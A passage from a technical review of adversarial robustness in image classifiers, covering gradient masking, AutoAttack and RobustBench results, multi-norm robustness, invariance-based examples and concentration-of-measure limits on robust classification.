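Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways in which a defence's design can produce this effect, and an attack for each:

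- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, as with rounding. Athalye and colleagues run the defence as designed on the forward pass, but replace the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the step returns something close to its input, as rounding does, the approximation can simply be "output equals input". They call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA.
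- Stochastic gradients come from defences that transform the image at random or use a random network. One gradient then reflects one random draw. The remedy is to average the gradient over many draws.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long loop of computation on each image, for example to move it towards a set of "natural" images. The attacker can search directly among images that the loop leaves unchanged, and so avoid differentiating through it.

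They then re-tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masking. The new attacks, run on these seven without the adversarial training that some had added, reduced accuracy to 0% for four, to 5% and 9% for two others, and to 55% for the last, which was tested on MNIST.

The two defences that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training. One trained a network on one-step attacks and on examples precomputed with another network, and it kept only 15% accuracy at about half the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The other, the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy at the full budget. Avoiding masking was therefore not enough to make a defence robust, but PGD training was the only CIFAR-10 defence in the group whose robustness claims largely held up.

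Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms of masking: one-step attacks beat many-step attacks, black-box attacks beat white-box attacks, or random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient methods miss. Attack success should also rise with the perturbation budget and reach 100% when the budget is unlimited. The 2017 results for CIFAR-10 look good by these standards, since PGD beat FGSM by 10 points and beat the transferred examples by 18.

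### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Checking for symptoms still relied heavily on the judgement of whoever ran the attack, usually the people who had designed the defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observed that even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines could evaluate a defence incorrectly. They introduced AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that need no tuning. Each attack runs only on the images for which the previous attacks failed.

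1. **APGD on the cross-entropy.** Auto-PGD (APGD) is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and reviews its progress at set points, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57 and so on. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving, it halves the step and restarts from the best point found. Early steps therefore explore the ball, and later ones refine the best candidate.
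2. **APGD on a different loss.** This attack uses the "difference of logits ratio" (DLR), explained below, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn. On CIFAR-10 that covers every wrong class.
3. **FAB.** Instead of looking for the highest loss inside the ball, FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a given wrong label. The attack succeeds if that perturbation is no larger than ε.
4. **Square Attack.** This is a black-box random search with 5,000 queries per image. It doesn't use gradients, so masked gradients cannot mislead it.

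The second loss addresses a weakness of the cross-entropy. Suppose a network gives an image scores of 8 for the right class, 6 for the runner-up and 3 for the next, with the rest far behind. The right class has a probability of about 0.88, and the gradient is informative. Multiplying every score by 100 does not change the predicted class, but the runner-up's probability falls to about 10^−87. 32-bit arithmetic stores that as zero, so the gradient vanishes and PGD stops working. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 network with nearly this problem. Almost all entries of its gradient were zero, and dividing its scores by a constant made PGD much more effective.

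The untargeted form of the DLR loss avoids this by taking a ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_y is the score of the right class, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example the loss is −(8 − 6)/(8 − 3) = −0.4, with or without the factor of 100. The loss is positive only when the network gives a wrong label.

The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Croce and Hein compared attacks on 43 networks trained for l_infinity robustness. The best standard version of PGD left them with an average accuracy of 54.84% using the cross-entropy loss and 50.47% using the DLR loss. APGD, which adapts the step size, reduced these averages to 54.00% and 48.53%. They then ran AutoAttack on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For all but two, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the drop was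 more than 10 points.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no gradient attack would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up well for their own CIFAR-10 network, but it was too optimistic as a general rule for testing defences.

AutoAttack is still the usual test, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable evaluation. AutoAttack's later stages often add nothing for networks with ordinary adversarial training. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, FAB and Square Attack found no adversarial examples that the two APGD attacks had missed, as expected without gradient masking. Shortcuts in running AutoAttack can shift the results slightly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and uses a quarter of the test images, and its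 figures are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's.

### The rules of RobustBench

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to published networks under fixed budgets. In the l_infinity norm, the budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet. RobustBench also ranks networks in the l_2 norm, with a budget of 0.5 for the CIFAR datasets. The threat model is white-box.

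Because AutoAttack can fail against masking, Croce and colleagues restrict which classifiers may enter their benchmark. A classifier must in general have non-zero input gradients, must always give the same output for the same input, and must not run an optimisation loop when classifying. These rules exclude the main sources of masking that Athalye and colleagues identified. They may also exclude some good defences, and Croce and colleagues accept that bias because the rules make the results more reliable. Entrants need a public paper and must normally share the trained weights so that the organisers can repeat the test.

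AutoAttack still overestimates the robustness of some networks that satisfy the rules. The software therefore issues a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the white-box attacks. This warning was prompted by a network that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Its designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced it to 7.40%. Anyone may submit a stronger attack on a listed network, and the leaderboard shows the lowest result in a separate "best known" column. This is the column to read because it gives the tightest upper bound available.

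Four published defences at the bottom of the CIFAR-10 list have clean accuracies between 89% and 94% and robust accuracies below 2%. A network with standard training has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%.

### Lower bounds from certified methods

Certified methods prove that no adversarial example exists in a given ball. For each unit in each layer, one approach computes a range that contains every value the unit can take as the input varies within the ball. If the computed range for the right class's score lies entirely above the ranges for all other classes, the network is robust on that image. The share of test images that pass is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Images that fail may still be robust, because the computed ranges are wider than the true ones and the excess builds up from layer to layer.

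One network on the RobustBench list has both a lower and an upper bound on its robust accuracy. It has five layers, and its designers trained it to be easy to certify. They can prove a robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the true value is known to within half a point. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. The large networks at the top of the list have no comparable proof. Croce and colleagues note that certificates often badly underestimate robustness when certification was not part of the training, and they leave lower bounds out of the ranking. Certificates also depend on correct software. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, reports that one test suite exposed bugs in three established verification programs.

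### The record on CIFAR-10

The following RobustBench entries show how robust accuracy at 8/255 has risen. In a WideResNet's name, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is how many times wider the layers are than in a basic network.

| Year | Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
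| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 (TRADES) | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Real photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

In 2017, the best attacks overturned about half of the network's correct answers. The best attacks overturn about one in five for the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, who used scaling laws to choose its size and training data. Under attack, that network still mislabels more than a quarter of all test images. The gains also depend heavily on extra images. Among the entries that list neither extra photographs nor generated ones, the highest robust accuracy is 58.09%.

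A better attack could lower these numbers, as happened to many earlier defences. Talluri reports that TRADES can mask gradients under some training settings, and that one later attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. But the "best known" column suggests that the margin is small for ordinary adversarially trained networks. Where a further attack has improved on AutoAttack for one of them, the difference is at most 0.13 points. The large drops are for networks with an unusual component. One of these is an adversarially trained network with an added layer that solves a differential equation. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%, but adversarial examples made on the original network, without the extra layer, cut that to 64.20%.

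The same problem affects the question of which network is in first place. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, goes by the AutoAttack column and names a WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse as the most robust, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. MeanSparse is an operator that Amini and colleagues add to a network after training. It replaces feature values close to their average with the average itself, on the idea that small variations there help an attacker more than they help classification. But an operator that ignores small variations also has a zero gradient for them. RobustBench therefore lists results for APGD with BPDA, which gives the attacker a usable gradient:

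| Network that MeanSparse modifies | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases the apparent gain disappears, and the modified network scores slightly below the original. In April 2026, the plain network of Bartoldson and colleagues was first on the leaderboard and its MeanSparse version was second.

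The leaderboard may no longer include the most robust networks. Bunzel notes that its newest entry dates from 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Their network is a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. They trained it with TRADES for 10,000 epochs on a mixture of real and generated images. RobustBench does not list it, so it lacks the independent re-test that listed networks get, but its design has no obvious source of masking. The result is probably the best on CIFAR-10 so far, by a little over a percentage point.

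### The record on ImageNet

The usual ImageNet budget is 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 figure. Bunzel's top network by AutoAttack score is again a MeanSparse network, built on Swin-L, a large transformer, with 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. BPDA lowered MeanSparse's measured robust accuracy on the CIFAR datasets, so the 62.12% could also be a few points too high.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a stronger result, not on the leaderboard, for a vision transformer with about a billion parameters. The network was adversarially trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion web images, and then on ImageNet. Most of that training used images shrunk to 84 pixels across to save computation. The network has 83.9% accuracy on clean images and 71.0% under AutoAttack, the latter 11.4 points above the previous record.

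## Does robustness inside one ball extend to other changes?

Each accuracy in the previous section is for an attacker who stays within a single ball, usually an l_infinity ball. A network that does well against this attacker may do no better than an undefended one against an attacker who uses another norm. It can also be wrong inside the original ball, if a small change turns the picture into something else.

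### A stand-in for "looks the same"

Mądry and colleagues wanted the set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity between images. They took the l_infinity ball from earlier work and left richer notions of similarity to future research. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant robustness inside such a ball as an easily scored toy problem and hoped its solutions would carry over to harder problems, according to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which Goodfellow co-wrote.

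The ball leaves out many changes that people barely notice. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting an image by one pixel looks subtle to a person but is usually a large change in any l_p norm. On MNIST, a shift that moves the edge of a white stroke onto a black pixel changes that pixel by up to 1, more than three times the usual budget of 0.3. Small rotations have the same effect.

The ball can also include changes that should alter the label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple. The perturbation had an l_2 length of 19, the same as moving every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by about 12/255. Random noise of that length was imperceptible. No l_2 radius is right for both changes. A classifier that is robust at a radius of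 19 has to give the pineapple image the same label as the goldfinch image, and one that is robust only at smaller radii may still change its label when the noise is added.

A better distance measure would fix this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as classification. Under a perfect measure, every image would be closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With one labelled example per class, a classifier could then label every image correctly by copying the label of the nearest example.

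### Trained in one norm, attacked in another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained versions of the same MNIST network against attacks in different norms, then tested each version against attacks in all of those norms. An attacker can turn ten pixels from black to white within the l_1 budget of 10, and four within the l_2 budget of 2.

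| Attack used in training | Clean | l_infinity, 0.3 | l_1, 10 | l_2, 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| l_infinity | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| l_1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| l_2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| Strongest of the three | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

The last column is union accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after attacks in every norm. Training in the l_infinity norm gave almost no protection against l_1 or l_2 attacks. Training in l_1 helped against l_2 attacks, and training in l_2 helped against l_1 attacks, but neither helped against l_infinity attacks.

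Gradient attacks alone would not have revealed the l_infinity-trained network's weakness to l_2 perturbations. Its accuracy was 78.1% under l_2 PGD but 14.0% under an attack that uses no gradients. Tramèr and Boneh attribute the difference to the threshold filters that Mądry and colleagues had found in their MNIST network. An l_2 perturbation can push a few black pixels past the threshold of 0.3, but the filter's gradient is zero below the threshold, so PGD has no gradient to follow toward it. A network can therefore have gradient masking in other norms even if it has none in the norm it was trained on.

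On CIFAR-10, with smaller budgets of 4/255 in l_infinity and 7.8 in l_1, some robustness transferred, mostly from l_1 training to the l_infinity ball. The l_1-trained network had 66.2% accuracy in its own ball and 53.4% in the l_infinity ball, while the l_infinity-trained network had 71.0% in its own ball and 16.4% in the l_1 ball.

Training in the l_infinity ball helped little against rotations and shifts. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker rotate a CIFAR-10 image by up to 30° and shift it by up to 3 pixels. The l_infinity-trained network had about 9% accuracy against this attack, compared with 5.9% for a network with standard training. A network trained on rotations and shifts reached about 83%, but it had 0% accuracy against attacks in the l_infinity ball.

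Proofs of robustness have the same limit. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) notes that a certificate covers only the norm ball it was computed for. Stronger networks still show this gap. Talluri tested ten networks from RobustBench and found that their accuracy was 23.5 points lower on average when the attacker could pick the worst of several norms. They were weakest against l_1 attacks. Talluri also reports that in MultiRobustBench, Dai and colleagues tested 16 networks against nine attacks at 20 strengths and found that accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing.

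*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) compared 21 attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that l_p training improved robustness to most semantic attacks, which change visible properties of a picture instead of adding small noise. However, training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce l_p robustness.

### Perturbations that exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that for some data, robustness in one norm rules out robustness in another. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x_0, equals y with high probability. The other d features are each normally distributed with variance 1 and mean yη, where η = α/√d for a constant α. Each of these d features predicts y very weakly on its own, but their sum predicts it well.

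If d = 10,000 and α = 3, then η = 0.03. The sum of the weak features has a mean of 300 or −300 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of the time. An l_1 attacker with a budget of 2 can move the sum by only 2, but an l_infinity attacker with a budget of 2η, or 0.06, can move it by 600, which is enough to change the mean from 300 to −300 or the reverse. If a classifier uses only x_0, the l_1 attacker can flip that feature, while the l_infinity attacker can barely move it.

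No classifier can avoid this choice. Suppose the l_infinity attacker takes an input with label +1 and shifts its weak features to look like those of label −1, while the l_1 attacker takes an input with label −1 and flips x_0. Both results have an x_0 that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1, and they follow the same distribution. Any prediction that is correct for one is wrong for the other, so a classifier's accuracies under these two attacks add up to 1. Stronger attacks may exist, so its average accuracy is at most 50%, no better than always predicting the same label.

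A second theorem gives nearly the same result for l_infinity noise and small rotations or shifts. The spatial attacker hides x_0 by moving it among the weak features. If x_0 can move to N positions, the average error is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N.

Tramèr and Boneh warn that such distributions are much simpler than real data. When they trained models on CIFAR-10 against both kinds of attack, the conflict was far milder than in the theorem.

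### Training on several norms

The obvious remedy is to attack each training image in every norm and train on the strongest attack. On CIFAR-10 this gave 61.1% union accuracy over l_1 and l_infinity. If the norms did not conflict, one network could have matched the best single-norm networks and reached 66.2%. The gap was larger on MNIST, where the network reached 52.4% when 71.8% would have been possible without conflict, partly because it again learned thresholds that mask l_1 and l_2 gradients.

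The multi-norm CIFAR-10 networks also reached 100% accuracy on attacked training images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest the networks may be memorising images because they cannot learn features that are robust to both attacks. The method takes more compute as the number of norms grows, since each norm needs its own attack.

Even a network trained on several kinds of change can fail when an attacker mixes them. When Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker split the budget between a rotation and l_infinity noise, instead of choosing one, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing l_1 and l_infinity noise on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

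Recent methods have brought modest gains. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, start with one network trained in l_1 and another trained in l_infinity, and find a curve between their weights along which every network is fairly robust. They take layers from four points on the curve and train a router to choose among them for each image. On CIFAR-100, with perturbations of up to 12 in l_1, 0.5 in l_2 and 8/255 in l_infinity, the combined network has 58.3% clean accuracy. Its union accuracy is 18.2%, compared with 15.9% for the best earlier method they tested. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, union accuracy rose from 37.5% to 39.7%.

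Union accuracy cannot exceed accuracy in the weakest norm, which for the CIFAR-100 network is l_infinity at 19.7%. Most of the images that this network classifies correctly under the l_infinity attack are also classified correctly under the other attacks. Which norm is weakest depends on the radii, and these vary between studies. *S2O* (2026) reports the best union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 at two settings, with l_infinity radii of 2/255 and 8/255.

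### When a classifier is too insensitive

The failures so far have been changes that should not affect the classifier's answer but do. Tramèr and colleagues studied the reverse, small changes that alter the true class but not the classifier's answer. They call these invariance-based adversarial examples.

One of their examples starts from an MNIST image of a 3. Their algorithm applies small rotations and shifts to images of other digits and picks the result closest to the original. It then groups the pixels where the two images differ and copies over only as many groups as it needs to change the digit. Here, changing 20 of the 784 pixels makes people read the 3 as a 5. A classifier trained to be robust to changes to that many pixels still classifies the image as a 3. The usual measure of robust accuracy counts this as correct because it compares the prediction with the original label.

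Tramèr and colleagues measured how often this happens by asking 40 people to label altered digits. They counted a change as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label. Their algorithm succeeded on 21 of 100 random test digits within the l_infinity ball of radius 0.3, the standard radius for MNIST. At radius 0.4, it succeeded on 37, and 88% of the edits that one of the researchers made by hand succeeded.

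They then tested a network proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy at 0.4. The network gave the original label on 96 of the 100 automated examples but agreed with the people on only 63. It agreed with them on 12% of the hand-made examples. The proof is correct, but it assumes that no change within the ball alters the digit. The 89.3% that Mądry and colleagues reported at 0.3 depends on the same assumption, so it probably includes some answers that people would call wrong.

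Adversarial training made this problem worse. On the successful automated examples at 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network trained with PGD at 0.3 never agreed with them. Larger training budgets led to less agreement, and even budgets below 0.1 left networks more vulnerable than an undefended one. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

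Oddly, such networks still do well on ordinary test digits. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to MNIST's centred and straightened digits. In such data, a crude feature can be both predictive and very hard to change. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, though it would be of little use for handwriting in general.

Some CIFAR-10 defences aim for robustness at 32/255, well beyond the usual 8/255, although changes of 25/255 can already mislead people. On ImageNet, a perturbation of 16/255, four times the usual budget, can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is another ImageNet class.

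### Do real attackers stay inside the ball?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would need to make changes that nobody can notice, and found no convincing case. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or add a border, because the viewers want the attacker to succeed. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over. Spammers write whatever gets through the filter instead of slightly altering a random message.

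An attacker may not need to change an input at all. In the test set attack, as Gilmer and colleagues call it, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training often makes this easier. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues mislabelled about one clean image in 8, compared with one in 21 after standard training. If all errors are equally bad, the accuracies on clean images and under PGD imply that adversarial training reduces total errors only when PGD attacks make up more than about 16% of inputs.

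Gilmer and colleagues also attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network with obvious changes that left the digit readable. Altering only the background reduced its accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at random typically fooled it within six tries and required no knowledge of the network. They concluded that solutions to the toy problem had mostly optimised the l_p metric directly and had not carried over as hoped.

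Defenders of the l_p ball accept much of this. Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, still regard robustness inside the ball as almost certainly necessary for resisting realistic attacks. They add that breaking an l_infinity defence with an l_1 attack is useful research but does not refute the defence, because its designers never claimed it would resist such attacks. They also give reasons for the work besides security, such as testing worst-case behaviour and measuring how far machine vision is from human vision.

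Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, likewise treat l_p robustness as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, and argue that nobody can formally define the alternative, semantic similarity. They also mention the opposite complaint, that the threat model is too strong because it lets the attacker control every pixel. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) argues that simplified problems drive progress, but that researchers should not concentrate too heavily on any one of them.

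The "minimum requirement" argument is convincing only for small radii. At 8/255 on photographs, a classifier that changes its answer is nearly always making a mistake. At 0.3 on MNIST, changing the answer is sometimes correct, so perfect robustness there would be a defect. Solving the easy problem first has also taken longer than expected. *Position* (2025) observes that robustness to l_p perturbations remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

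### Geometry depends on the norm and the radius

The proposal that natural images permit robust classifiers because of their geometry is therefore incomplete until it specifies a norm and a radius. A classifier can be right throughout the balls around two images with different labels only if the balls do not overlap, which requires the distance between the images to be more than 2ε. Suppose that each of the 20 pixels that separate the 3 from the 5 goes all the way from black to white or back. With the MNIST budgets of Tramèr and Boneh, the distances compare as follows:

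| Norm | Distance between the 3 and the 5 | Twice the budget |
|---|---|---|
| l_infinity | 1 | 0.6 |
| l_2 | 4.5 | 4 |
| l_1 | 20 | 20 |

The balls are well separated in the l_infinity norm, very close together in l_2, and touching in l_1. Raising the l_2 budget from 2 to 2.3 would make the l_2 balls overlap.

Distances measured within a data set can also overstate how far an image can be changed before people would see it as a different class. The altered 5 is not in MNIST, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an unlimited number of digits prepared in the same tidy way might not include it. So the classes in the data may be further apart than the classes people recognise.

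Even when a robust classifier exists for each of two balls, there may be none that is robust to both. In Tramèr and Boneh's example with 10,000 weak features, the sign of x_0 reliably predicts the label under the l_infinity attack, and the sign of the sum of the weak features does so under the l_1 attack. But no classifier does better than chance against an attacker who can choose either attack.

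## Why do some theorems say that robust classifiers cannot exist?

In many high-dimensional spaces, any set that is not extremely small lies close to almost every point. If the data are spread over such a space, an attacker can use a small change to move almost any input into the set that the classifier labels wrongly or assigns to other classes, unless that set is extremely small. This argument does not depend on the classifier's design or training.

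The underlying property is concentration of measure, which means that almost every point lies close to any set that holds half the probability. Several papers from 2018 used it to prove limits on robustness. They differ in their assumptions about the data and in whether their limits apply to a classifier that makes no mistakes.

### Concentration of measure on a sphere

If a point is chosen uniformly at random from the unit sphere in n dimensions, the squares of its coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n. For n = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, that is 0.018. Nearly the whole sphere therefore lies within a few hundredths of its equator, the set of points whose first coordinate is 0. The same is true for any other choice of axis.

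The ε-expansion of the southern half of the sphere is that half plus every point within a distance ε of it, measured along the surface. On an ordinary globe with ε = 0.1 (about 640 km on the Earth), the expansion covers 55% of the surface. In 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, it covers at least 98.7%. In 3,072 dimensions it leaves out less than one part in 7 million, because a point outside it must have a height of at least almost 0.1, or 5.5 times the typical size.

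In general, the share of the sphere outside the expansion is at most

δ = √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

The isoperimetric inequality extends this from half-spheres to sets of any shape. In the plane, the best-known case, a circle has the shortest boundary of all shapes with a given area. On the sphere, a round cap grows the least when expanded by ε, compared with all other sets that cover the same share of the surface. A half-sphere is a round cap, so any set that covers at least half of the sphere, however scattered, has an ε-expansion at least as large as a half-sphere's.

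### The proof for the sphere

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, used these two facts to limit the robustness of any classifier on the sphere. Suppose the inputs of class c follow some probability density, and let V be the peak of that density divided by the uniform density. A class spread evenly over the sphere has V = 1, and a class confined to a tenth of the surface has V of at least 10. The classifier gives every point a label. Choose a class c that receives at most half of the surface, which is true of every class except possibly one. The proof then takes four steps:

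1. Let R be the region that the classifier labels c. The rest of the sphere covers at least half of the surface.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, the ε-expansion of the rest is at least as large as that of a half-sphere. It therefore covers at least 1 − δ of the surface.
3. Call an input from class c safe if the classifier labels it c and also labels every point within ε of it c. A safe input lies outside the expansion in step 2, so the safe points cover at most δ of the surface.
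4. The density of the class is never more than V times the uniform density, so a random input from the class is safe with probability at most Vδ.

So with probability at least 1 − Vδ, the classifier either mislabels the input or has an adversarial example within ε of it. The result also holds in the l_2 and l_infinity norms, because the distance between two points in either norm is never greater than the distance along the surface.

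For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is −3,071 × 0.01/2, or about −15.4, and δ is about 1.3 × 10^−7. If a class has V = 1,000, at least 99.98% of its inputs are misclassified or vulnerable. The bound reaches zero, and so guarantees nothing, only when the density somewhere is at least about 7 million times the uniform density.

A distance of 0.1 on this sphere is a tenth of the input's length, or an l_2 distance of 2.8 for a uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image. That is more than five times the budget of 0.5 that RobustBench uses. Scaling the RobustBench budget to the sphere gives ε = 0.018. The safe set may then cover 38% of the surface, and V = 2.7 is enough to make the bound useless. The conclusion is much weaker for small perturbations because the exponent contains ε².

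The theorem applies even to a perfect classifier. If every point on the sphere has a true label and the classifier always returns it, almost every member of a spread-out class still lies within 0.1 of a point in another class. The corrupted-instance definition, which Shafahi and colleagues use, counts this as a failure of the classifier, even though every label is correct. So the theorem limits the data as much as the classifier, because a class this spread out cannot stay 0.1 away from the others.

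The proof assumes that every point gets a class label, so a classifier could avoid the theorem by answering "don't know" over most of the sphere. Shafahi and colleagues point out that an attacker could still do damage by pushing images into the "don't know" region.

### The proof for the cube

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube, not on the surface of a sphere. The cube has no simple counterpart to the round cap, because the shape that expands least depends on its volume and on ε. Shafahi and colleagues therefore start from the Gaussian distribution, for which the shape that expands least is known. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t. If a set has Gaussian probability Φ(a), its ε-expansion in the l_2 norm has probability at least Φ(a + ε). Half-spaces, which contain everything on one side of a flat boundary, attain this minimum.

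Applying Φ to each coordinate of a Gaussian vector gives a uniformly random point in the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), so points up to √(2π)ε apart in the Gaussian space land within ε of each other in the cube. A set that fills at least half of the cube therefore has an ε-expansion with volume at least Φ(√(2π)ε).

To get a simpler formula, one can use the standard estimate that 1 − Φ(t) is less than exp(−t²/2)/(√(2π)t). Setting t = √(2π)ε turns this into exp(−πε²)/(2πε). The last two steps of the sphere proof then work as before. If U is the peak density of the class, with the uniform density equal to 1, the share of inputs that are misclassified or vulnerable is at least

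1 − U × exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

The published theorem has −2πε² in the exponent, which makes the bound look stronger than it is. The appendix leaves out a factor of 1/2 from its estimate of the normal tail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give the corrected form.

| l_2 budget | What it corresponds to | Peak density U at which the bound is empty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | The same number as the l_infinity budget of 8/255 | Any |
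| 0.5 | The RobustBench l_2 budget for CIFAR-10 | About 7 |
| 1.74 | Every CIFAR-10 value moves by 8/255 | About 146,000 |
| 3.5 | The average squared change of the 0.5 budget, at 224 × 224 pixels | About 10^18 |

A class can easily exceed a peak density of 7 in high dimensions. If three of the 3,072 values stay in the darker half of their range in every image of a class, the images fit into an eighth of the cube, and U is at least 8. At a budget of 0.5, the theorem then guarantees nothing about that class.

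The last row shows why people associate these theorems with high dimension. A fixed average change per pixel amounts to a larger l_2 distance in a larger image. If U stayed the same as the resolution rose, nearly every image would eventually become vulnerable, but U can rise too. At 224 × 224 pixels, confining about 60 of the 150,528 values to half their range is enough to bring U to 10^18. Shafahi and colleagues give enlarged MNIST digits as an example where the two effects cancel exactly.

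They also prove a version for an attacker who may change only k of the n values, but by any amount. At least a fraction 1 − 2U × exp(−k²/n) of the class is then misclassified or vulnerable. If the attacker may change 200 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, this bound stays above zero until U reaches about 226,000.

### Why the cube bound is weak for l_infinity attacks

The l_infinity bound is the same as the l_2 bound for the same ε. At ε = 8/255, it is 1 − 5.1U. U is at least 1, so the bound is always negative at this ε, even for a class spread evenly over the whole cube.

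The bound is much weaker for an l_infinity attacker with a budget of 8/255 than for an l_2 attacker with a budget of 1.74, even though the first attacker can also move an image by up to 1.74 in the l_2 norm. It can move that far only towards the corners of its ball, and those directions may be of no use. For example, a classifier might compare a single pixel value with 0.5. To change its answer, the attacker has to move that value across the threshold, and changing the other 3,071 values doesn't help. A budget of 8/255 therefore expands the darker half of the cube from 50% of the volume to 50% plus 8/255, or 53.1%. The Gaussian argument guarantees at least Φ(√(2π) × 8/255), which is also 53.1%, so no theorem about all possible classifiers on the cube can do noticeably better, although this classifier would be useless for recognising photographs.

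Shafahi and colleagues get a tighter bound when the classifier assigns only a small share f of the cube to class c. Everything outside that region then starts with a volume of 1 − f instead of one half, and the bound becomes

1 − U × (1 − Φ(a + √(2π)ε)), where Φ(a) = 1 − f

They mention ImageNet as a realistic case. Its 1,000 labels divide the cube, so at least one label covers at most a thousandth of it. For f = 0.001 and ε = 8/255, the bound is 1 − 0.000765U, which is well above zero for a wide range of densities.

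Most of this is ordinary misclassification, however. A class with a peak density of U can have at most a share Uf of its probability inside a region of volume f. The classifier therefore mislabels at least 1 − Uf of the class before anyone attacks it. The following table separates the two parts for f = 0.001:

| Peak density U | Wrong without an attack, at least | Wrong or vulnerable at 8/255, at least | Difference |
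|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.92% | 0.02 points |
| 100 | 90% | 92.3% | 2.3 points |
| 500 | 50% | 61.7% | 11.7 points |
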